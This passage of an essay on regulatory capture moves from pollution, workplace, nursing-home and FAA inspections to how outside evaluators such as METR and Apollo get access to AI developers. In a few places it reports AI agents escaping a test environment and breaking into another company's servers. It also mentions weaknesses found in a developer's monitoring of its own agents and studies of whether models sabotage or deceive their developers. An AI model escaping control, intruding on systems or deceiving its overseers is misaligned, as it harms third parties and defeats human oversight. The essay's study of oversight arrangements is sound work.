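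The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors had chosen themselves. Inspectors had been concentrating on the plants they suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. Some of those visits were follow-ups. In January 2009, for example, the board ordered a plant to close. It inspected the equipment the plant then installed, found it inadequate, and ordered the plant to close again in May. The board let the plant reopen in June after it had changed its production process.

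Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board directs cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The estimate comes from a simulation based on a model of the board's behavior, in which the board chooses its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible, and a captured regulator would have other aims. But in the actual inspections, chosen visits caught more extreme violators, which would be surprising if inspectors had mainly been protecting the worst polluters.

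This complicates attempts to prevent capture by binding inspectors to rules. Choosing plants by lottery keeps inspectors from avoiding their friends' plants, but also prevents good inspectors from following up on suspicions. If the threefold estimate is right, a lottery would reduce pollution more than inspectors' own choices would only if capture removed more than about two-thirds of the value of the visits they choose.

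The board's information about pollution was still poor, and Duflo and colleagues find that better monitoring would reduce emissions. A regulator could let inspectors choose most of the plants they visit and assign a few visits at random. If the random visits found serious violations at plants that inspectors never choose, that would be a warning, though a researcher would still have to find out whether the inspectors had been protecting those plants or had just guessed wrong.

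### What workplaces lose without inspections

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent relative to the uninspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

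California's lottery differed from Gujarat's in that the regulator first limited it to industries with many injuries, then chose at random which workplaces in those industries to inspect.

These results apply most directly to partnerships that exempt members from routine inspections, as OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs do. In a group of workplaces that would have 1,000 injuries a year without inspections, inspections like California's would prevent about 94. A partnership that replaced them would have to prevent more than 94 by other means to make workers safer than inspections would. It might well do so, and its members may have fewer injuries to prevent, but the California study did not test a partnership.

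### Complex technologies with few inspectors

A regulator of a new and complicated technology may have only a handful of qualified organizations to choose from. By contrast, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and its auditors measured standard pollutants with standard equipment. Italy had over 150,000 certified accountants who could enter the lottery.

Random assignment could still remove the reward for leniency. Suppose three organizations can evaluate a firm's product. If the firm chooses, the most lenient one may get the contract every year, but under a lottery each has a one-in-three chance regardless of what it reported last time. The same applies to an AI developer that picks and pays its own evaluator. But an evaluator that also sells the firm advice would still have a reason to please it, because a lottery doesn't affect that income.

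A lottery among three organizations is much worse at breaking personal ties than a lottery among many, because the same people will soon meet again. Vannutelli notes that mandatory rotation of American corporate auditors has had limited effect because a few large firms dominate the market. Duflo and colleagues see a possible advantage in such a market because large audit firms have reputations to protect, but they think recent American experience shows that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

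Frequent reassignment is also wasteful when the audited organization is complex. An auditor can learn a textile plant's outlets in a day, whereas a financial auditor may need months to understand a client's books. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assignments of more than one year in such cases. Italy's three-year terms are encouraging, because municipal finances improved as soon as the new auditor arrived and stayed better throughout the term.

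Rechecks are the hardest part to copy because they need a second group of qualified people who do not compete for the same clients, and a question with a right answer. Laboratories that test the same outlet ten days apart should get similar results, but experts may disagree in good faith about whether a complicated system is safe. An accuracy bonus would then pay the first expert to guess what the second will think. A regulator could more safely recheck narrower facts, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether someone else who repeats them gets the same results.

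A shortage of inspectors strengthens the case for letting them direct their own work. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, summarizes the second Gujarat experiment in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The summary explains that regulators use discretion because there are more polluting firms than a few qualified inspectors can cover. Where only a few firms make the technology, an agency can visit all of them, and the choice that matters is what to examine at each one. If a firm makes that choice, it can steer inspectors away from its worst problems, even if someone else selected and paid them.

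## Interviews, surveys and document studies

In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest once plants stopped choosing and paying them, and the researchers could detect this without knowing what the auditors thought. But cultural capture is a claim about what officials think, so researchers have looked for it by questioning officials and the people they oversee.

### Nursing-home inspectors in Australia

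*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) measured capture as an attitude among Australian nursing-home inspectors. It found three distinct attitudes that people might call capture. Some inspectors identified with the industry, some sympathized with the problems particular homes had meeting the standards, and some were not tough about enforcement.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in outlook. Past jobs did not predict identification with the industry or sympathy for it, but hopes of a future job there did. This fits Laffont and Tirole's idea that job prospects influence officials, although inspectors who already like the industry are also more likely to want to work in it.

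The inspectors' attitudes and careers explained little about how toughly they enforced the rules. The standards may have left them little room to act on their opinions, or the questions may have missed the opinions that mattered. Either way, choosing inspectors by outlook or career would have done little to toughen enforcement. Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture arises from situations rather than from an inspector's character, and that restricting movement between an agency and the industry is a flawed policy.

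US patent examiners favored their future employers, which seems to contradict the nursing-home results. But the examiners were most generous when firms were recruiting, which also suggests that the situation matters more than the person. A cooling-off period could still be useful in such situations, and the nursing-home results are mainly evidence against imposing one everywhere.

According to *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, tougher inspectors were also more likely to leave the agency over time. Suppose an office has ten tough inspectors and ten lenient ones. Each year 20 percent of the tough ones and 10 percent of the lenient ones leave, and the office replaces them with equal numbers of each. The tough inspectors' share will eventually fall from half to a third, even though no inspector has become more lenient. A researcher who compared long-serving inspectors with newcomers might conclude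 that the industry had made the veterans more lenient. (Jin and Lee avoided this mistake in their restaurant study by adjusting for how strict each inspector was.) Rotating inspectors would not stop the tough ones from leaving. The agency would have to find out why they leave. One possible reason is that their managers disapprove of them, as the FAA managers who complained of "rogue inspectors" did.

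### What the FAA learns from disclosures

Interviews in American aviation show more clearly what closeness is like in practice. Mills and Reiss (2014), in *Secondary learning and the unintended benefits of collaborative mechanisms*, argue that when an airline discloses a violation, regulators also learn how the airline divides its work, what usually goes wrong and how its staff deal with it. They call this "secondary learning." In the earlier example of the cargo door, the missing measurement would be the violation, and the FAA might also learn that mechanics at this airline rely on the printed card and seldom see the original order.

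*Ensuring Compliance From 35,000 Feet* (Mills, Koliba and Reiss, 2018) draws on 13 interviews from 2009 and 2010 with officials from the FAA, NASA, four airlines and a trade association. One of the researchers also watched two meetings of the three-party committees that review employees' reports. In more serious cases, these committees question the employee by telephone or in person, so inspectors learn things about the airline that they would not learn from a spot check. Mills and colleagues think the local FAA office is therefore well placed to judge an airline's safety culture and to notice if the airline is encouraging staff to report only minor violations. Interviews are good evidence that inspectors receive this kind of information, but weaker evidence of how often they act on it.

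Officials called the employee reports "our most valuable source of safety information" in Mills's 2011 dissertation, which is quoted in *Proliferation of voluntarily-submitted safety information*, a page by the Dutch aerospace research center NLR. People who run a program have reason to praise it, but Reiss reports that the dissertation also found a connection between voluntary reports and the airworthiness directives the FAA issued, which gives the officials' view some support. She presumes that the effect on safety was good but says it is hard to measure.

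### How the partners kept each other's trust

*The role of trust in the regulation of complex and high-risk industries* (Mills and Reiss, 2017) found that the FAA used formal protections to create trust nationally, while local offices had to build it through personal relationships. Trust therefore varied from place to place, often with the local regulator's style of enforcement.

The national database of safety reports shows how the formal protections worked. Airlines and unions did not want to hand over reports that identified them, partly because competitors might see the reports. One airline's program manager told Mills and colleagues that the program "lives and dies on confidentiality." The FAA hired the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, to put a server at each participating airline. The reports stay on that server with names removed, and MITRE searches them only after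 a joint board of industry and FAA members approves the question. The combined results do not identify any airline.

The same manager said his relationship with the union's four representatives was excellent because he had known them for years and several had worked for him. Such personal ties build trust and help a committee reach consensus, but they can also make a member reluctant to press a colleague.

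A manager at another airline complained that the union's representative treated each report as a disciplinary hearing and always blamed training, staffing or unclear instructions. That habit is a good reason to have a union on the committee, though it may well have been tiresome, because in a case like the cargo door the instructions are at fault.

An airline's director of regulatory compliance said the company was "strategic" about the fixes it offered the FAA after its own disclosures, and would not replace a computer system just because it had a quirk. That may be a sensible use of money, but inspectors need some way to tell whether such a flaw is minor or hazardous. The FAA's auditors later described an airline that missed a second mandatory inspection after failing to finish an upgrade to its tracking system.

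Trust can also lead a regulator to ignore warnings, as Mills and Reiss illustrate with Southwest. According to the congressional record that Mills and colleagues draw on, Southwest's maintenance officials met the FAA supervisor to ask him to replace an inspector who was pressing them about airworthiness directives with someone "more friendly." Telephone records also showed that FAA inspectors sometimes warned the airline of coming inspections so that it could disclose violations first. The request for a friendlier inspector is the kind of deliberate industry action that Carpenter and Moss's test requires. It strengthens the case that the office was captured, but it does not prove that the request caused the supervisor to let the overdue aircraft fly in 2007.

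### Who can hold the partners to account

The protections that persuade airlines to report also limit the public's access to the reports. Mills and colleagues distinguish three kinds of accountability: to voters, elected officials and courts; to the market; and within and between organizations. In their account, the FAA's programs make the airline, the union and the regulator answer more to each other and less to everyone else. Passengers cannot use the reports to choose a safer airline. Someone injured by a hazard that an airline had already disclosed can still sue, but may not be able to get the disclosure as evidence.

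Any partner can take a dispute to a member of Congress, and that threat gives the others a reason to behave. But partners seldom do this, because a hearing may also embarrass the partner who asked for it and would damage the trust the program depends on.

Mills and colleagues argue that involving either the FAA inspectors' union or the mechanics' union would probably have prevented the Southwest affair. A union could have given the complaining inspector an ally outside his chain of command. But none of the 13 interviewees represented a union, so the case for union involvement comes largely from the other partners and the two meetings. A union seems most likely to help when its member has been ignored or blamed, and less likely to help when it does not represent the victim, as in the El Paso accident.

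Heavy fines can also discourage disclosure. The FAA bases fines for aircraft that violate a directive on the number of flights, so an airline that keeps flying them has more to lose each day by admitting the violation. Yet removing the fines would be worse. In an interview for Federal News Network's *Lessons learned from collaboration at FAA*, Mills said that without the threat of a fine, firms have no incentive to disclose. A regulator can keep the fines and reduce this drawback by checking quickly whether a violation has stopped, before the fine for admitting that it hasn't becomes very large.

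### FAA staff on pressure from industry

Mills's interviews took place before the 737 MAX crashes. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned MITRE to survey the staff of its Aviation Safety organization, which certifies aircraft and oversees airlines. According to FlightGlobal, MITRE ran the survey between October 2019 and February 2020, held focus groups and interviewed 17 executives and labor leaders. About a quarter of the 7,100 staff responded.

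Bloomberg News' *FAA safety specialists say agency managers have pro-Boeing bias* (2020) reports that 49 percent of respondents disagreed that the FAA makes data-driven safety decisions regardless of outside pressure. Only 39 percent said industry had an appropriate level of influence on those decisions, but 69 percent were comfortable reporting safety concerns.

In their comments, employees said that companies which saw them as an obstacle would go to senior FAA managers or to Congress, and that this led to decisions friendlier to industry. *FAA employees report industry pressure, question agency safety push in survey* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that they also described an "unwritten code" of being more "liberal-minded" about risk. One employee said that meeting Boeing felt like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons." In *After Report Confirms Industry Pressure, Cantwell Calls on Sec.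 Chao* (2020), published by her office, Senator Maria Cantwell noted that the service that certifies aircraft did worst on measures such as holding leaders accountable.

Employees can reliably report that a company appealed to their managers, but they know less about why a manager then sided with the company. Still, their complaint matches the House committee's account of the 737 MAX. If the complaint is right, rotating front-line inspectors would not help much, because the company is putting pressure on the managers above them.

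The low response rate makes the percentages unreliable as estimates for the whole staff. If every respondent answered the question about data-driven decisions, the 49 percent amounts to roughly 870 people, or 12 percent of the workforce. The true share could be much lower or higher than 49 percent, depending on whether unhappy employees were more eager to respond or more afraid to. The crashes and the criticism that followed may also have made staff more pessimistic than usual.

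Congress responded by requiring the FAA to assess the safety culture of this staff every year through 2031, according to Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey*. Later surveys reached more people but asked different questions:

| Survey | Response rate | What it asked about |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 – February 2020 | 25% | Safety culture, including outside pressure |
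| September 2022 | 30% | General workplace culture, plus 13 added questions, mostly on reporting safety concerns |
| October – November 2023 | 37% | Ten traits of a good safety culture |

In the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), FAA officials interpret the 2023 results as showing that employees feel they can speak up without retribution, but acknowledge that leaders need to explain their decisions better. Because the survey questions changed, it's difficult to tell whether the pressure reported in 2020 has eased. The managers whom employees criticized also belong to the organization that interpreted the new results, and outsiders have little chance to check those results. The FAA's *2024 AVS Safety Culture Assessment DMP* (2025) states that the agency will not release the 2024 survey data because doing so could put employees at risk. That precaution is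 reasonable, but an independent body could analyze the answers without publishing them.

Surveys would have limits even if everyone responded. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2022) warns that surveys alone do not reliably reveal an organization's deeper assumptions, because its members take them for granted. Staff in an office that has fully adopted the industry's outlook might report no pressure.

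### Experts on industry influence over AI policy

Research on capture in AI has mostly examined how governments write the rules, since there have been few AI inspectors to survey. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

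The interviewer showed them a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. They could also add their own. They named these most often:

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Firms influence which problems policymakers take up |
| Advocacy | 13 | Firms take part directly in policymaking |
| Academic capture | 10 | Firms influence researchers and think tanks that advise policymakers |
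| Information management | 9 | Firms control what policymakers learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Policymakers defer to people whose standing they admire |
| Media capture | 7 | Firms influence the press, which influences policymakers |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that industry would obtain weak rules or none, whereas much public debate had focused on large developers using strict rules to keep out competitors. Some pointed to the European Union's AI Act, where companies had pushed for a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher threshold for counting a model as advanced.

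These numbers are counts of experts who named a channel, and they do not measure how often firms used it or whether it changed a policy. The seventeen experts follow the same debates and may share the same impressions, and showing them a list probably made some channels easier to remember. For advocacy, there is also evidence that does not depend on their recall. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and that industry hired 85 percent of them.

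The experts also disagreed about the purpose of AI regulation. In 15 interviews they said it should prevent harm, but together they named 14 goals, including innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts by stating the public interest, so two experts could agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether it was capture.

### Counting capture in the news

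In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of corporate capture drawn from earlier research and media reports. They then searched for these mechanisms in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

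The most common categories were "narrative capture," such as claims that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law," which covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labor law. The prominence of narratives is consistent with the emphasis on agenda-setting in Wei and colleagues' interviews. But both methods are better at detecting influence that is visible from outside. Journalists report the speeches that executives and ministers make at summits, while a company that quietly persuaded an official to drop a test would be much less likely to appear in the count.

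Many of the instances, taken individually, would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test. A firm may argue sincerely, and sometimes correctly, that a rule will hold back innovation, but this is capture only if it moves policy away from the public interest. A firm that breaks copyright law has not captured a regulator if the regulator then pursues it. The list is more useful as a guide to where investigators might look. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the team could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

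### What companies tell regulators in public

Public comments give researchers a more direct record of what firms put in front of officials. US agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before adopting it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. The researchers used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. On hand-annotated comments, the model found about 90 percent of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82 percent of the sentences it returned were correct.

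Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. Governments, universities and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. Every kind of commenter cited its own work, but a small cluster of organizations accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture.

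That conclusion is fair for the density of evidence, but Wagner's theory of information capture is about volume. Suppose a company submits 40 pages with one source per page and an advocacy group submits ten pages with two. The company cites half as many sources per page, but officials have twice as many of its sources to check and four times as many pages to read. The researchers also left out supplementary reports attached to comments, where a firm might put much of its technical material. Firms can also state facts about their own systems without citing anything, and officials may have no other source for those facts.

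Comments are only one way to reach an agency, and an agency that cites a comment has not necessarily followed it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly from well-funded groups, perhaps to protect the rule in court. Other research has found that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. To learn whether this is true of AI, a researcher would need to compare each draft rule with the final version, identify who asked for each change, and judge whether the change served the public.

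## How AI developers and their evaluators work together

Since 2023, governments and nonprofit groups have tested the models of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI, to check what these companies tell regulators. In most cases the developer gives testers access voluntarily and decides how much they see.

### Government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023 and in 2025 renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), respectively. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with both institutes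 and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release.

Neither institute can demand a model or stop a company from releasing one. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still listed formal authorization for CAISI among the things safety advocates should seek from Congress. In December 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A developer that withdrew from its agreement with either institute would face no inspections or fines from that institute, unlike an airline that stops disclosing violations to the FAA, so the institutes cannot press developers very hard.

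Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Both had little choice but to hire from the developers, because few people outside the industry knew how to test the developers' models. Geoffrey Irving came to the British institute from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the American one, had led a safety team at OpenAI. Past jobs in the industry they inspected made little difference among Australia's nursing-home inspectors, but those inspectors had legal standards to enforce, and the institutes' staff have no such standards.

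### Reviews that needed the developer's approval

The private evaluator with the most access is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. Its terms were once much stricter. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether an attacker could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, for dangerous purposes, and made 17 recommendations. METR (2025) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account.

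A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) inside the four companies. Each company received a private report and could then approve which nonpublic evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

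METR also began to review redactions. In March 2026 Anthropic removed five passages from a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) read the passages and concluded that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It disputed one label, which gave "public safety" as the reason for a redaction when operational security was also involved. Readers of such a review rely on METR's judgment that a redaction was harmless, rather than the developer's.

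### Three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI

An evaluator who tests a model over the internet learns little about how its developer uses it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that the risks from a developer's own AI agents depend on the agents' tasks and permissions and on who monitors them. These details change constantly and are hard to reproduce outside the company. Charnock and colleagues therefore favor embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

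In the first such placement, in March 2026, just one METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic received the full 26-page report and some METR staff received a redacted version, according to the summary site 4o4-ai. The public got a much shorter post. Secrecy is easy to defend here because the details could help someone evade the monitors, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how serious the weaknesses were.

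The second placement followed an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI initially allowed them two days on site and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose work was often unreliable.

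Three people working for six days put in at most 18 working days, less than an FAA principal inspector spends with one airline each month. The team still published a detailed report in late August, and OpenAI gave a METR employee and a Redwood employee another three weeks to stress-test its monitoring. METR published an account of that work in October and again reported several new weaknesses.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

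On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. In it he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee.

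Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made a wider but vaguer commitment through the White House. They signed an agreement to conduct independent evaluations, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. "Independent evaluation" could cover anything from a permanent team in the office to a week of remote testing by a contractor. OpenAI later cited the accord when it announced short, narrowly defined assessments. If OpenAI reads the accord correctly, signing it does not oblige a company to give evaluators employee-level access.

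### An evaluator that Anthropic pays

Six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards from the inside. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

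Anthropic chose Accenture as its evaluator and pays it directly, much as Gujarat's plants chose and paid their own auditors under the old rules. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic justified paying directly by the urgency of the work and said that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

The comparison is imperfect. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who were short of money for the work, Accenture should have enough, but it would have more to lose if Anthropic ended the contract. It also earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, and those customers might buy less if its evaluators found Anthropic's models unsafe.

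The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Having several clients would make Accenture less dependent on any one, but a reputation for leniency would still help it win business if every developer can pick its own evaluator. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the developers they examine.

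### METR's team at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Before the placement, Anthropic had said it was discussing work that METR would pay for itself.

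Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how its models are built. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal what was removed.

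METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle see more and can publish freely. Anthropic assigns the levels, so an evaluator that hopes to move up has a reason not to annoy it. Nursing-home inspectors who hope for a job in the industry have a similar incentive, except that their reward is a salary instead of access.

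Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, and that six people will spend most of their time just keeping up. The comparison is also weak because METR's six lack the legal powers of a regulator, and examiners at the New York Fed deferred to the banks even with those powers behind them. METR's six have only their right to publish, so the redaction rules matter more to them than to a bank examiner.

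### The report with most of its best evidence missing

A separate METR project showed how much those rules matter. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

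METR published its findings on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup.

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from this report, whereas in October it had agreed to redact only narrow categories. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, and it listed the important evidence in a table showing what it could and could not discuss. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's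 judgment more than is ideal.

That is a serious limitation because the evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of it allowed several plausible readings, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to reconcile it. Even the measurements METR could publish depended on its method. Anthropic's index of test scores implied a speedup of 1.9 times, but including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Another expert with the full data might reasonably reach a different estimate, but no outsider can currently make one from that data.

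Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to achieve it and so increase the risks METR worries about. He also said the project was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised.

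It is unclear whether the October terms would have kept more of the evidence in the report. The terms protect details of model architecture, and Anthropic has also described information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If the agreed categories cover those subjects, a future report on the same question could omit much of the same evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

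Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to explain what the records mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said their misconduct went beyond this and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It called the conduct a "breach of trust" in a later statement but gave no details, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*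 (2026).

The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing and told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denied sharing any intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

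Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled. An employer may have good reasons to keep such details private, and an employee can both raise valid concerns and break a confidentiality rule. The unsubstantiated complaint against one of Southwest's FAA inspectors is a reason to be cautious about unexplained accusations against people who report problems, but it is not evidence about these three researchers.

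Whoever is right, an OpenAI engineer who does not know exactly what the three were dismissed for will probably tell METR less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the dismissals by stating in writing what staff may share with evaluators.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes many of the terms.

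- **METR** will look for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that its developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than what METR had proposed.
- **Apollo Research** will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will publish two reports.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
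- **Goodfire** will examine the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

METR takes no money from developers. Less is publicly known about whether OpenAI pays the other three. Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluator's team and chooses which employees the team can speak to. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

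| Evaluator | What it can see | What the developer can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR's research-speed project at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Any nonpublic information |
| METR's team at Anthropic | About what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Access "comparable to an employee's" | No settled standard |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and staff | Confidential information, including evidence |
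| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and staff | Results about internal-only models |

OpenAI seems to have allowed a fair amount of time. If Apollo's six people work full time for four months, they will put in 24 person-months, about four times what METR put into its study of Anthropic's research. The limits on what the assessors can see and say are more important.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. This rule offers weaker protection than it appears to, because some evidence is both. For example, OpenAI could have a training record that shows a model deceiving its developers removed on the grounds that it is confidential. Apollo can then explain how the redaction weakens its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing.

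The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that managers ignored a warning from a monitoring system. If OpenAI won't confirm this and no record of the warning exists, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Readers would not know whether OpenAI declined because the statement was false or because it was embarrassing. The rule guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact, but FAA inspectors learned much of what they knew about airlines from conversations like these.

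The three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees. He notes that the assessors will have no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that none of the projects checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. He still thinks the projects are worthwhile and the partners credible. As of December 2026, OpenAI's assessors clearly have less access than an employee, though the gap may narrow, since OpenAI calls this a first phase.

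### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

AFP reports that critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It says it is funded mostly by donations and cannot accept any made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. The summary of this rule on its website does not mention investors. METR also uses significant amounts of free tokens from the companies it evaluates. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could presumably buy some of the tokens it now gets free, but donations cannot replace access to unreleased models.

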